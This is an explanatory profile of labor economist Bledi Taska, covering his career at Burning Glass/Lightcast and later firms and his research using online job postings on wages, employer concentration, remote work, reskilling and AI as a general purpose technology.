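# Bledi Taska: the career and research of a labor economist who works with online job postings

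## Who is Bledi Taska, and what posts has he held?

Bledi Taska is a labor economist based in Boston. Since September 2026 he has been chief economist of QS Quacquarelli Symonds, a higher-education company best known for the QS World University Rankings. He became known for his earlier work at Burning Glass Technologies, which collected online job postings and sold data on what employers were asking for. Burning Glass has since merged with another data company, Emsi, and the combined company is now called Lightcast.

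Economists know Taska mostly as a co-author. He and university researchers have used millions of job postings to measure wages, employers' market power, remote work and the spread of artificial intelligence. QS (2026) said in announcing his appointment that his work has appeared in the *American Economic Review*, one of the profession's most selective journals, among other places.

Taska has a BA and an MA in economics from the University of Athens and a PhD in economics from New York University. His employers' announcements do not include the years of his degrees or the subject of his dissertation.

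### Burning Glass, Emsi and Lightcast

Krishna Gopinath, Ted Crooks and Anu Pathria founded Burning Glass in 1999 to help recruiters read résumés by software. A résumé parser takes a page of free text and sorts it into fields, such as past employers, degrees and skills, that a computer can search and compare. Taska (2022), in *Data Is in Our DNA*, recounts that Matt Sigelman and Joshua Ticktin bought the company in 2002 and applied the parser to online job postings. A posting holds much the same items as a résumé, seen from the employer's side, so the same software could do both jobs. (Some of the founders' technology had a second life in finance: the credit-scoring company FICO bought it to detect fraud.)

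Burning Glass took most of a decade to move into labor-market data. According to Lightcast's *History*, the company released a program in 2004 that parsed résumés and postings and matched them to each other. In 2008 it launched a product to help state labor departments deal with unemployment, and New York was the first client. In 2011 it released Labor Insight, a database that let customers analyze postings directly, and its first classification of skills. A classification of 1,000 occupations followed in 2014. By then Burning Glass was also working in Britain and New Zealand, and in 2018 it bought Tabulaex, a Milan firm whose postings covered 11 more European countries. The investment company KKR took a major stake in Burning Glass in 2019.

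Two University of Idaho economists, Kjell Christophersen and Hank Robison, built a model of how much a college adds to its local economy, and in 2001 they founded Economic Modeling Specialists, Inc. (Emsi) to sell studies based on it. The company later specialized in government statistics. Federal agencies withhold figures that might reveal a single employer's data, and from 2007 Emsi sold versions of the federal employment tables with the gaps filled in.

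Burning Glass Technologies and Emsi merged in 2021. Burning Glass announced that KKR, by then its largest investor, would put more money into the combined company, while Emsi's owner, the nonprofit Strada Education Network, would give up its investment. Sigelman was to run the new company under the name Emsi Burning Glass. In the last week of June 2022 the company, now under Chris Kibarian, was renamed Lightcast, as FE News reported in *Emsi Burning Glass Announces New Name*. Older papers therefore refer to "Burning Glass data" and newer ones to "Lightcast data" when they mean the same line of job-postings data. The Burning Glass Institute, a nonprofit research group also dating from 2021, uses Lightcast's data but is separate from the company.

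Taska was the company's chief economist under all three of its names. The OECD's *Bledi Taska* introduced him to a conference audience as chief economist of Burning Glass Technologies, and The Conference Board's *Bledi Taska* lists him as chief economist of Emsi Burning Glass. At Lightcast he was also executive vice president.

It is much less clear when he started. TalentNeuron, a later employer, said he had spent eight years as executive vice president and chief economist at Lightcast, in an announcement that HRTech Cube carried as *TalentNeuron Appoints Bledi Taska as Chief Data & Analytics Officer*. Lightcast had used that name for little more than a year when he left, so the eight years must include time at the earlier companies. Yet TalentNeuron listed Burning Glass as a separate, previous post. Counting back eight years from 2023 gives a start around 2015, and he was certainly supplying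 Burning Glass data to academic economists by October 2016. The year he became chief economist remains uncertain.

### What the chief economist did

Lightcast and its predecessors made their money by selling data and software to employers, colleges and governments. Taska led a team of economists and data scientists who helped develop those products, supported public policy research, and worked with academics and international organizations. While he was at Burning Glass, the OECD listed the team's current projects as skills mismatch, automation and career pathways, AI adoption, and gaps between labor supply and demand.

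Taska supplied academics with data and also wrote papers with them. Lightcast's list of research that uses its data includes his paper with J. Carter Braxton on technological change and the cost of losing a job (*American Economic Review*, February 2023). It also includes his paper with Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis on whether machine learning is a general purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and sets off innovation in the industries that adopt it (*Research Policy*). Such collaborations give professors detail that no government survey collects, and they give the company evidence from outside its sales department that its data is good enough for serious research. They also mean that an employee of the company selling the data co-wrote studies that make it look good, which is a reason to look closely at how those studies check the data, but not to dismiss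 them.

His most public duty was writing a weekly newsletter, the "Letter from the Chief Economist", which he started the week the company changed its name. It usually covered economic news and a research paper he thought worth reading. The first issue began with the company's history, then reported that US output for the first quarter of 2022 had been revised to an annual decline of 1.6% and that consumer confidence had fallen for a second month. The paper he chose was a study of Saudi Arabia's largest online learning platform, where people had turned to computer and telework skills at the start of the pandemic and were then more likely to stay employed. Taska concluded that people will retrain if they get the chance, so governments should expand opportunities to do so.

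By December the letter had become a regular commentary on inflation, interest rates and hiring. In *Rate Hikes Slow, Inflation Cools, And 2022 In Review*, Taska (2022) named the shortage of workers as a main theme of the year, with nearly two openings for each unemployed person in the United States. He thought the economy was still on course for a soft landing.

Sometimes he used the letter to explain his own research. In *WFH's “Tesla Effect”*, Taska (2023) discussed a working paper on remote work that he had written with Stephen Hansen, Nicholas Bloom and others. He explained that postings give a lower figure for remote work than surveys of workers do, because a person hired for an office job may later start working from home, while someone hired to work remotely seldom moves to the office. The same letter discussed the failure of Silicon Valley Bank that month. He left the causes to banking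 specialists and focused on the effect on interest rates. He expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate by a quarter of a point the following week, which it did.

### The reskilling report

The best-known policy project from his Burning Glass years is a January 2018 report on which jobs workers could move into if their own disappeared. The World Economic Forum published it with the Boston Consulting Group and Burning Glass, and his current QS staff profile lists it among his selected publications.

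The World Economic Forum's *Towards a Reskilling Revolution* (2018) examines which other jobs a given worker could realistically do. The analysts broke 958 types of US job down into tasks, knowledge, skills, abilities, education and experience, using O*NET, the federal government's database of occupations, and more than 50 million postings that Burning Glass had gathered in 2016 and 2017. They then used a method Burning Glass had developed to give every pair of jobs a similarity score between 0 and 1. A computer programmer and a web developer score 0.92, which counts as a close fit. Anything below 0.85 counts as a poor one.

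Jobs that seem very different can score high on the scale. An office clerk and an aerospace technician score 0.81, and a programmer and an anthropologist 0.82, so the results depend almost entirely on the cutoff the analysts chose. They knew that the score alone would allow too many moves, so they also ruled out moves between jobs with very different demands for education and experience. A move also had to be desirable, which meant a stable job with decent pay. The analysis assumes, as the report states openly, that people who hold a job have the skills it requires.

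The Forum gave the main results in *Reskilling Revolution Needed for the Millions of Jobs at Risk* (2018). The report used a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that technology and other factors would disrupt 1.4 million American jobs by 2026, 57% of them held by women. Without retraining, 16% of workers would have no other job that matched their skills, and another 25% would have only one to three. Retraining raised the average number of options from 10 to 48. With about two years of retraining, the workers at risk could earn an average of $15,000 more a year, and up to 95% of them could find better-paid work. However, 70% would have to leave their line of work.

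Without retraining, at-risk women had 12 job options on average and at-risk men had 22. Retraining raised those averages to 49 and 80. Still, the analysts expected the moves to raise pay for 74% of the women and 53% of the men.

All of these are estimates of which moves would be possible, based on a comparison of job requirements. The analysts did not follow workers through retraining or count how many employers would hire a former cashier with a new certificate, so the $15,000 and the 95% are better read as upper limits than as forecasts. The method is still useful for identifying moves to investigate. It also shows what postings add to official statistics, since O*NET describes occupations in broad terms while the Burning Glass database distinguished some 15,000 separate skills.

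### Posts since 2023

Taska left Lightcast between March 2023, when he was still writing his letter for the company, and 12 September, when SkyHive (2023) announced him as its head of analytics. SkyHive, a software company in Palo Alto, California, maps jobs, skills and pay so that employers and governments can plan retraining. Taska built predictive models for workforce planning there and stayed on after Cornerstone, a larger maker of training software, took over the company.

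By mid-November 2025 he had become chief data and analytics officer at TalentNeuron, which sells labor-market data to large employers. This was more of a management post. HRTech Cube described the task as bringing the company's research, data science and engineering teams under one head. QS announced his present appointment on 10 September 2026, so if he joined TalentNeuron in 2025, he stayed less than two years, and perhaps less than one.

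At QS he will focus on North America and on the link between degrees and jobs, using the company's own data on universities, students and employers. This is his first post at a company whose main customers are universities, although colleges had for years bought data from both of the companies that merged to form Lightcast. QS's account of his career omits SkyHive. The fullest list of his earlier posts is in the National Academies' *A Data Infrastructure for Measuring the Care Economy*, which gives SkyHive, Lightcast and Burning Glass, from latest to earliest, without dates. The lists of his publications also differ slightly. The National Academies name *Nature*, while QS names *Nature Cities*, a separate and much newer journal from the same publisher.

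He has continued his academic research through these job changes. In May 2023 the Oxford Martin School introduced him as a visiting fellow of its program on technological and economic change (*'Remote work across jobs, companies, and space' with Dr Bledi Taska*, 2023). He presented a paper on remote work there and is still a coauthor of the later version from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. That version, *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space* (Hansen, Lambert and colleagues), covers nearly 600 million postings and extends the series to 2026.

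### Advisory and committee work

Taska's employers say he has advised many public bodies on skills, education and labor-market policy, including the OECD, the World Bank, the European Commission, UNESCO, the G20 and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In his profile, QS uses the looser phrase "advised or collaborated with", which is probably safer, because his employers do not specify in their announcements what he did for each body or when.

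Taska sits on a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. The committee studies the care economy, which covers care for children, the old and the sick, whether for pay or within the family. Indiana University (2025) announced that the health economist Kosali Simon had been appointed to chair the committee. Taska is one of 12 other members, most of whom study health care, child care or how people use their time.

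Much of this work barely appears in official figures, because no one pays for it or because surveys define it in different ways. The National Academies have asked the panel to review the existing data, consider standard definitions and recommend improvements. They have also asked it to judge whether government records and commercial data, the field Taska comes from, could supplement surveys. The study is still in progress.

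## How are job postings turned into data, and what have they shown about wages and employers?

Whether commercial data can supplement a government survey depends on how the company produces it. Taska and two Burning Glass colleagues, Layla O'Kane and Zhou Zhou, described the process in an appendix to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), an annual collection of statistics on AI. The company then collected postings from over 45,000 online job sites and had records going back to 2010. Lightcast now draws on more than 220,000 websites and has over 435 million US postings, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026). The growth in sources makes comparisons over time harder, because part of any rise in postings may come from collecting from more sites.

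### From advertisement to record

In an invented example, a dental practice in Dayton, Ohio, needs a billing clerk and puts an ad on its own website on 3 March. Within a week, two job boards copy it. The headline is "SR. BILLING CLERK - Dayton!!" The pay is $21 an hour, and applicants need a high school diploma, two years' experience and a knowledge of Excel.

The company's software checks its sources daily, so it finds this ad three times. A second program removes the duplicates, keeping one copy dated 3 March. Without that step, a job advertised on ten boards would count as ten jobs. If the ad is still up in April, the database does not count it again.

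The software then extracts facts from the text. In the *Supplemental Appendix* to their paper on the pay of new hires, Taska and Jonathon Hazell, an economist at the London School of Economics, describe how this works for job titles. A language-processing model divides the posting into parts, such as the descriptions of the employer and the position, and picks out the raw title. The software matches that title to the company's existing list of titles, removes the place name and tidies the punctuation. It ignores pay at this stage, which matters for research on wages because otherwise two ads for the same work might get different titles only because one paid more.

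The record for the invented ad would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First seen | 3 March |
| Job title | Senior Billing Clerk |
| Employer and place | Name of the practice; Dayton, Ohio; zip code |
| Occupation | Billing and posting clerks |
| Industry | Offices of dentists |
| Education and experience | High school diploma; two years |
| Skills | Microsoft Excel, billing |
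| Pay | $21, hourly |

The occupation and industry codes are the federal government's, so researchers can compare the postings with official statistics. The company uses its own classification for skills, which had over 17,000 entries in 2021. It also groups related skills into clusters, which Taska and others have used to measure demand for AI. Lightcast now codes seniority as well. According to Wang and colleagues, it labels a posting junior or senior only when the wording is clear and puts the rest in an intermediate group, which therefore includes postings whose seniority is unclear.

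### How well postings cover the labor market

The obvious benchmark for Burning Glass's data is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers how many jobs they have open. Burning Glass counted a posting only in the month it first appeared, while JOLTS counts a vacancy in every month it stays open. If an employer takes three months to find a clerk, the job adds one to the Burning Glass total but appears in three monthly JOLTS figures.

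Taska, O'Kane and Zhou therefore scaled up the Burning Glass count before comparing it with JOLTS, using the ratio of new to active ads in Help Wanted OnLine, a separate count of online job ads. If that source had two active ads for every new one, 100 new Burning Glass postings would count as 200 active ones. On this basis, Burning Glass captured roughly 85% of the openings in JOLTS in 2016. The jobs it missed were mostly in small businesses, such as a restaurant with a sign in the window, and in union hiring halls.

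Hazell and Taska (2023), in *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires*, give a lower figure of 70% of all US vacancies, citing 2014 research by Anthony Carnevale and colleagues. The AI Index appendix uses a scaling method from the same research. The two figures may differ because more hiring had moved online by 2016, but the coverage rate is still an estimate that depends on the scaling.

A database can also cover most jobs and still have the wrong mix of them. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn, economists from outside the company, compared Burning Glass postings with government data on vacancies and employment. They found that the postings overrepresented occupations and industries that require more skill. This bias was fairly stable over time, so the postings are safer to use for measuring trends than levels.

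Even a database that included every ad would not show what happened after each ad was posted. The Dayton practice might hire someone who has never used Excel, pay her $23 an hour, or cancel the opening, and its record would be the same in each case. The skills listed may describe the person an employer hopes to find or a technology it intends to adopt, rather than the work its staff do now. Also, only about 20% of Burning Glass postings included pay in the decade that Hazell and Taska studied.

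### How few employers recruit in a local market

If only one or two employers in an area hire for a given occupation, they can pay less without losing staff to rivals. In *Concentration in US labor markets* (2020), José Azar, Ioana Marinescu, Marshall Steinbaum and Taska used postings from 2016 to measure how common this is. They defined a labor market as one detailed occupation in one commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work.

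For each market they calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which antitrust authorities use to judge mergers. Here it is the sum of the squares of each employer's percentage share of the postings. If three employers post 50%, 30% and 20% of the ads for billing clerks in one area, the index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A single employer would give 10,000, and ten equal ones 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized employers that would produce the same score, about 2.6 in this example.

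The average US labor market had a concentration score of 4,378, equivalent to 2.3 employers. About 60% of markets scored above 2,500, the level at which US antitrust guidelines then classed a market as highly concentrated. Because most people work in larger markets, these accounted for only 16% of employment, which is a better guide to what a typical worker faces. Wages were lower where concentration was higher, and concentration did not vary with an occupation's skill level.

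The exact numbers are less certain than the general picture. An earlier version, Azar, Marinescu and colleagues' *Concentration in US Labor Markets*, had an average of 3,953 and put 54% of markets above the threshold for high concentration. The estimates probably make markets look more concentrated than they are, because they leave out many small businesses and treat each occupation as a separate market, even though a billing clerk can also apply for bookkeeping jobs. The correlation with wages also doesn't prove that concentration lowers pay, since a poor rural area may have both few employers and low pay for other reasons.

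Azar, Marinescu and Steinbaum (2017), in *Labor Market Concentration*, had already found high concentration and lower pay in over 8,000 local markets, using data from the job site CareerBuilder.com. This is some support from a different data source, so the finding is unlikely to be an accident of how Burning Glass collected ads. Taska was not an author of that paper, but the other three economists worked on both studies.

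Taska co-wrote two more papers on employer concentration, with other co-authors. In *Employer Concentration and Outside Options* (2021), Schubert, Stansbury and Taska tried to isolate the effect of concentration on hourly pay in more than 100,000 markets between 2011 and 2019. They found the largest losses among workers who cannot easily switch occupation. In *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labour Market Concentration* (2024), Azar, Marinescu, Taska and two co-authors found that raising the minimum wage does less harm to employment where few employers dominate hiring.

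### Why pay for new hires rarely falls

Economists have long argued that unemployment rises in recessions partly because wages do not fall. In many of their models, the pay of new hires matters most because it affects whether a firm thinks a new job is worth filling. This pay is hard to measure because surveys follow workers, not jobs. If firms hire more baristas and fewer bankers, the average pay of new hires drops even though neither job pays less.

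Hazell and Taska got around this by comparing successive postings for the same job, which they defined as one job title at one establishment. For example, the CentraCare hospital group in St. Cloud, Minnesota, advertised for a health unit coordinator in 21 quarters over seven years and listed the hourly pay each time.

Hazell and Taska's data run from January 2010 to June 2020. Removing postings without pay cut the sample by 82%, and removing those with a pay range instead of a single figure cut the remainder by 63%. They also needed the job title, the establishment and postings in at least two quarters, which left about 3 million observations, or 0.8% of US vacancies. This sample has too many jobs in transportation and retail and too few in health care, so it does not share the tilt toward skilled work that Hershbein and Kahn found in the full database. Hazell and Taska tested the sample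 against the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. A 1% difference in average posted pay went with a difference of about 1% in the pay that newly hired workers reported, though the match was noisy.

Because most jobs do not appear every quarter, the economists had to estimate how often pay changed in between. They assumed that changes occur at a constant rate, λ. The chance of a change within one quarter is 1 − e^(−λ), and pay stays the same for 1/λ quarters on average. They estimated the quarterly chance of a change at between 17% and 19%. At 18%, λ is about 0.2, so pay typically stayed the same for about five quarters. In their main estimate, pay had a 12% chance of rising and a 4% chance of falling in any quarter.

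They then compared changes in pay with changes in state unemployment. When unemployment fell by one percentage point, posted pay for the same job rose by about 1.35%, but when unemployment rose, pay hardly changed. The average pay of all new hires showed no such pattern, because shifts in the mix of jobs made the estimates about twenty times less precise.

The evidence that pay does not fall in bad times is stronger than the evidence that it rises in good ones. When Hazell and Taska account for the time between postings in the appendix, the increases in good times disappear, but pay still does not fall in bad times. They argue that this adjustment is misleading because unemployment affects how often firms advertise, and that the original result holds under other ways of allowing for wage trends. Their argument is reasonable, but the finding that pay rises in good times depends on accepting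 it.

The results may also not apply to other recessions or to pay that is not advertised. The only national recession in the period came with the pandemic, which was unusual because it kept many people from working as well as reducing demand for workers. Employers that do not advertise pay may be more willing to cut it, and some applicants bargain for more than the posted amount. However, the share of ads with pay did not change in downturns, and posted pay was just as slow to fall in occupations where bargaining is uncommon.

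In *National Wage Setting*, Hazell, Taska, Christina Patterson and Heather Sarsons used similar data and found that many firms offer identical pay for the same job in different parts of the country.

### Teaching a model to recognize remote work

Software can copy a pay figure from an ad, but telling whether the job allows remote work often requires interpretation. A search for the word "remote" would also pick up ads for jobs at remote mining sites and ads that rule out remote work. Hansen and colleagues used 30,000 classifications by human readers to train and test a language model to identify postings that offered hybrid or fully remote work. In the 2023 version of their paper, they applied the model to more than 250 million postings and reported 99% accuracy, far better than keyword lists.

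The newest version covers more than twice as many postings, with 98% accuracy. Hansen and colleagues found that their model matched or beat the leading general-purpose AI models at a fraction of the cost, which matters with hundreds of millions of ads to read. High accuracy can be misleading when few ads offer remote work. If 5% did, a program that never flagged any would still be right 95% of the time. But false alarms would have inflated the low pre-pandemic figures proportionally more than the later ones, so they would tend to make the growth look smaller than it was.

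Hansen and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2025, the share of postings offering at least one remote day a week more than tripled in the United States and rose at least fivefold in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They also found big differences in this share between employers in the same industry hiring for the same occupations. The kind of work therefore cannot fully explain these differences, and managers' preferences probably account for much of them.

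### Can outsiders check the results?

The papers show that Taska worked for the company that sold the data. The title page of the 2023 version of Hazell and Taska lists his affiliation as Burning Glass Technologies, although he had moved to SkyHive by then. The text names Burning Glass as the supplier of the data. Hazell thanks university centers and nonprofits for funding. The AI Index appendix appears under the data supplier's name and opens with a paragraph promoting its services.

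The conflict of interest is most serious for claims about the data itself. High coverage helps Burning Glass sell its data, and the 85% figure came from its own staff. The company had a less obvious interest in any particular finding about wages or employer concentration.

Four referees commented on the wage study, Hazell and Taska (2025), before the *American Economic Review* published it, and a replication package is available. Rebuilding the sample from the original ads also requires access to Lightcast's database. Researchers with no connection to Taska do get that access. Wang and colleagues at Purdue University, for example, worked with the full text of job ads from a collection of more than 188 million. With the text, a researcher can check whether the software chose the right occupation or skills for an ad. It is much harder to tell from the database which ads Lightcast never collected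 or wrongly removed as duplicates.

Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus*, say that restricted access and a lack of common standards hinder research with job ads. They are building public statistics from the National Labor Exchange, a collection of US postings, and have released their code and language models. Public data like this would let economists test some of Taska's findings without relying on his former employer's data.

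## Do job postings show that AI is a general purpose technology?

Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) compared 21 new technologies in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, which *Research Policy* published in 2023. They concluded that machine learning, together with a group of related data tools, was among the most likely to be a general purpose technology. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Outsiders can already test this finding without data from Taska's former employer, because patents and government surveys also provide evidence on it.

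A general purpose technology keeps raising productivity after the gains from most inventions would have tailed off, because each improvement prompts inventions in the industries that use it, and those inventions give the technology's makers a reason to improve it again. Electricity first powered street lights and street railways, but most of its effect on productivity came later, from household appliances and reorganized factories.

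### Why patents give the answer late

Goldfarb and colleagues took their three tests of a general purpose technology from the economist Timothy Bresnahan: wide use, ongoing technical improvement, and innovation in the industries that apply it. Enthusiasts have called blockchain, 3D printing and many other technologies general purpose, usually because many people were interested in them, but such interest is relevant only to the test of wide use.

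Earlier researchers mostly tested such claims with patents. The usual method counts how often later patents cite earlier ones, and citations take about a decade to build up. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas, for example, judged electricity by the citations that patents from the 1920s received between 1976 and 2002. Patents also record invention rather than adoption, so a retailer that starts forecasting its sales with machine learning has no reason to file one. An inventor who files waits three years on average for the grant. But a firm that wants to use a new technology usually has to find people who know it, so its job ads should show its plans sooner.

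### Four measures from 202 million ads

The study uses 202 million US postings that Burning Glass collected between January 2010 and October 2019. The economists took their candidate technologies from the "hype cycle," a list of emerging technologies that the consulting firm Gartner publishes each year. They kept every technology on the lists from 1995 to 2019 that also appeared among Burning Glass's skills. They excluded tablets and drones because these did not match any particular skill.

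A posting counted as a machine learning job if it listed at least one skill from the machine learning cluster, and as a research job if it listed a skill from any of four research clusters, such as laboratory research or research methodology. About 2% of all postings counted as research jobs. Goldfarb and colleagues used skills rather than job titles partly to exclude market research, but some remained. One of their examples of a research job involving virtual reality is a vice president's post at Synchrony Financial that called for focus groups and consumer research.

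They measured wide use by how evenly a technology's postings were spread across industries. They measured ongoing improvement by the number of research postings that mentioned the technology and the share of its postings that were for research. They measured innovation in other industries by how evenly those research postings were spread across industries.

Both measures of spread are Gini coefficients, which economists normally use for income inequality. In an invented example, four industries post 10, 20, 30 and 40 ads that mention some technology, for a total of 100. The differences between the six possible pairs of industries add up to 100 (10 + 20 + 30 + 10 + 20 + 10). Dividing that by the number of industries times the number of ads (4 × 100 = 400) gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If the industries post 0, 5, 15 and 80 ads instead, the differences add up to 250 and the coefficient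 is 0.625. If every industry posted the same number, it would be 0. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which Taska used for employers, mainly reflects the largest shares, so the Gini coefficient is better at showing that many industries have almost none of the postings.

### The check against patents

In 2020 Sergio Petralia published a way to identify general purpose technologies from patents without counting citations. Goldfarb and colleagues adapted it to 20 of their technologies, leaving out polymer science because its keyword was too vague. They counted how many patents mentioned each technology each year and how many patent classes those patents fell into.

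Technologies with evenly spread postings had more patents, in more classes, as did those with many research postings. But technologies with a high *share* of research postings had fewer patents. The economists had not predicted a direction for that measure, but the result is awkward for them because they later count a high share in a technology's favor.

They then tested whether postings could predict patents five years ahead, after allowing for the patents a technology already had. All four measures helped to predict the number of patents, although a high research share again predicted fewer. A Gini coefficient 0.1 lower for all postings was associated with about 15% more patents five years later. The results were much weaker for the number of patent classes, which is closer to what "general purpose" means than the number of patents is. Only the spread of research postings clearly predicted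 the number of classes, and that pattern did not hold over six years. The test also covers only 20 technologies and five years of outcomes.

### Where machine learning ranked

The table gives the paper's figures for machine learning and some of its rivals. A lower Gini coefficient means a more even spread.

| Technology and year | Gini, all postings | Research postings | Research share | Gini, research postings |
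|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, 2010 | 0.78 | 989 | 13.6% | 0.86 |
| Machine learning, 2019 | 0.65 | 19,772 | 13.0% | 0.60 |
| Cloud computing, 2019 | 0.62 | 11,274 | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| Robotics, 2019 | 0.57 | 6,405 | 6.1% | 0.64 |
| Telecommunications, 2010 | 0.56 | 4,044 | 1.7% | 0.67 |
| Telecommunications, 2019 | 0.55 | 6,354 | 1.6% | 0.74 |
| CRISPR gene editing, 2019 | 0.95 | 2,609 | 71.1% | 0.90 |

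In 2019 machine learning had the most research postings of the 16 technologies in the main ranking, and those postings were the most evenly spread. It came fourth for research share and fifth for wide use. No other technology did well on all four measures. CRISPR had by far the highest research share, but few industries were hiring for it. Machine learning postings of all kinds had grown about 21-fold since 2010, yet the research share had hardly changed, so research postings had grown at about the same rate.

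The main ranking has 16 entries instead of 21 because machine learning stands in for five related skills (data science, data mining, big data, business intelligence and natural language processing). Employers often asked for these skills together. In 2019, 54% of the ads for natural language processing, the handling of human language by computer, also mentioned machine learning, as did 36% of those for data science. Machine learning was not the clear leader of the group, since data science had more research postings and business intelligence was spread much more evenly across industries, with a Gini coefficient of 0.42. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore credited the whole cluster.

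They also admit that in 2010 they would not have identified machine learning as widely used, because it appeared in only 7,255 ads, concentrated in a few industries. The commercial promise of deep learning, the technique behind the later boom, became clear only in 2012, when it did strikingly well in an image-recognition contest. The research columns would have offered some evidence of machine learning's potential, since it already ranked third in 2010 on each of the three research measures, behind technologies such as telecommunications and robotics. A low score for a young technology such as quantum computing, which had 95 postings in 2010, is weak evidence about its future.

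The ranking only compares the 21 technologies with one another. No one knows what score makes a technology general purpose, so even the top one could fall short. The closest benchmark is telecommunications, which other researchers had already classed as a general purpose technology. Machine learning in 2019 scored higher than telecommunications on all three research measures. But telecommunications was a mature industry by 2010, and its most inventive years may have been over. A fair comparison would need postings from when it was new.

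As in Taska's other studies, the postings show what firms intended to do, not what they did. Research jobs are also an imperfect sign of technical progress because, as the economists point out, many scientists use microscopes without improving them.

### What has happened since 2019

The job postings data end three years before ChatGPT's release. Natural language processing, the field that produced large language models, was the only technology in the data cluster in which Goldfarb and colleagues saw no signs of a general purpose technology. They were right about the cluster as a whole, but their ranking did not show which part of it would matter most.

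Businesses' use of AI has grown. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses every two weeks, and for years it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization, reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% by September 2025. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the bureau began asking about AI in any business function in November 2025, so the share now includes firms that use it only for tasks such as customer service. The share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Some of the increase from 10% is therefore due to the new wording.

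Counting firms understates how many people work with AI, because large firms adopt it more often. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a higher figure from a November 2025 survey of individuals, about 41% of whom used generative AI for work.

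Adoption remains uneven. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* names information and finance as sectors with high use, and both were already among the leaders in demand for AI skills before 2019. In a 2020 paper on health care, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis found that hospitals seldom asked for AI skills compared with employers in other industries. AI now meets the test of wide use more clearly than it did in 2019, but it is still far from universal among businesses.

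Ongoing improvement is the easiest of Bresnahan's criteria to confirm. Goldfarb and colleagues had to infer it from the number of researchers firms wanted to hire, but anyone can now compare older and newer AI systems directly. Language models struggled to stay coherent for a page in 2019, and by 2026 they could write and test working software.

It is harder to show that AI leads to innovation in the industries that use it. A firm whose chatbot answers customers counts as an AI user in the Census survey, but it may have invented nothing. There are striking examples, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Data on where AI developers work can provide broader evidence.

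Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire (2025), in *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?*, used a 2021 survey of 46,213 workers in 29 European countries. Of those who wrote programs with AI methods, only about 13% worked in the information and communication sector, while 17% worked in manufacturing and 8% in health and social work. Among other programmers, 19% worked in information and communication. One would expect a general purpose technology to be spread across sectors in this way. However, some respondents may have misunderstood the question. Almost 8% of the workers with at least upper secondary education said they programmed with AI, compared with 1.5% of those interviewed by telephone.

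Taska and three co-authors had found a related pattern among listed American firms outside the industries that mainly sell AI to others (Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues, 2020, *AI Adoption and Firm Performance*). The share of these firms advertising for AI skills rose from 17% in 2010 to 45% in 2018, and firms that sought more of those skills also tended to spend more on research and development. This is weak evidence that one led to the other, because successful firms may simply have had money for both. The economists found no reliable link between demand for AI skills and productivity.

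Job postings have probably become a worse measure of the spread of AI since then. Alekseeva and colleagues could use them to measure adoption because a firm that wanted AI had to hire specialists to fit it to its own data. A firm can now subscribe to a language model without hiring anyone. Repeating the 2019 ranking today would still show which firms are building with AI, but it would miss many of the firms that only use it.

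### What employers offer for AI skills

If demand for a technology grows faster than the number of people who understand it, employers should have to pay those people extra. Taska studied this with Liudmila Alekseeva, José Azar, Mireia Giné and Sampsa Samila in a 2021 paper in *Labour Economics*. *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (Azar, Alekseeva and colleagues, 2020) is the working paper version.

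The researchers identified AI jobs from a list of specific skills. The version in the companion paper on firms has 71 entries, from "machine learning" and "computer vision" to programs such as TensorFlow, and an ad counted if it listed any one of them. The count is cautious because it leaves out ads that asked only for general software or statistics skills, even if the work involved AI. AI postings rose about tenfold, from roughly 21,000 in 2010 to a projected 220,000 in 2019, but were still less than 1% of all postings.

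Demand for AI skills was highest in computing occupations, followed by engineering, the sciences and management. By sector, it was highest in information, professional services and finance. Firms with higher market values, more cash and more research spending asked for AI skills more often.

AI postings offered salaries 11% higher than other postings from the same firm, and 5% higher than others with the same job title. The first figure is larger because it also reflects differences between kinds of job. A firm's data scientists, for example, would earn more than its receptionists even if their work didn't involve machine learning. Firms that sought a lot of AI skills also offered more for their other jobs, which suggests that some of the pay advantage comes from working for a prosperous employer.

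The premium was highest for managers, and a finding in the companion paper may explain why. Growth in sales and investment was associated with demand for managers with AI skills, but not reliably with demand for computing specialists who had them. Perhaps firms benefit most when the people who choose projects understand what AI can do, although growing firms may just be better able to afford such managers.

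A newer British estimate is much larger. Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany published *Skills or Degree?* in 2023 and later extended their data to mid-2024, analyzing about 11 million postings from Lightcast. Advertised pay for AI jobs was around 75% higher than for the average job. After adjusting for other differences between postings, they estimated the premium for AI skills at 23%. One of them repeated that figure in the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality*, alongside premiums of 13% for a master's degree and 8% for a bachelor's.

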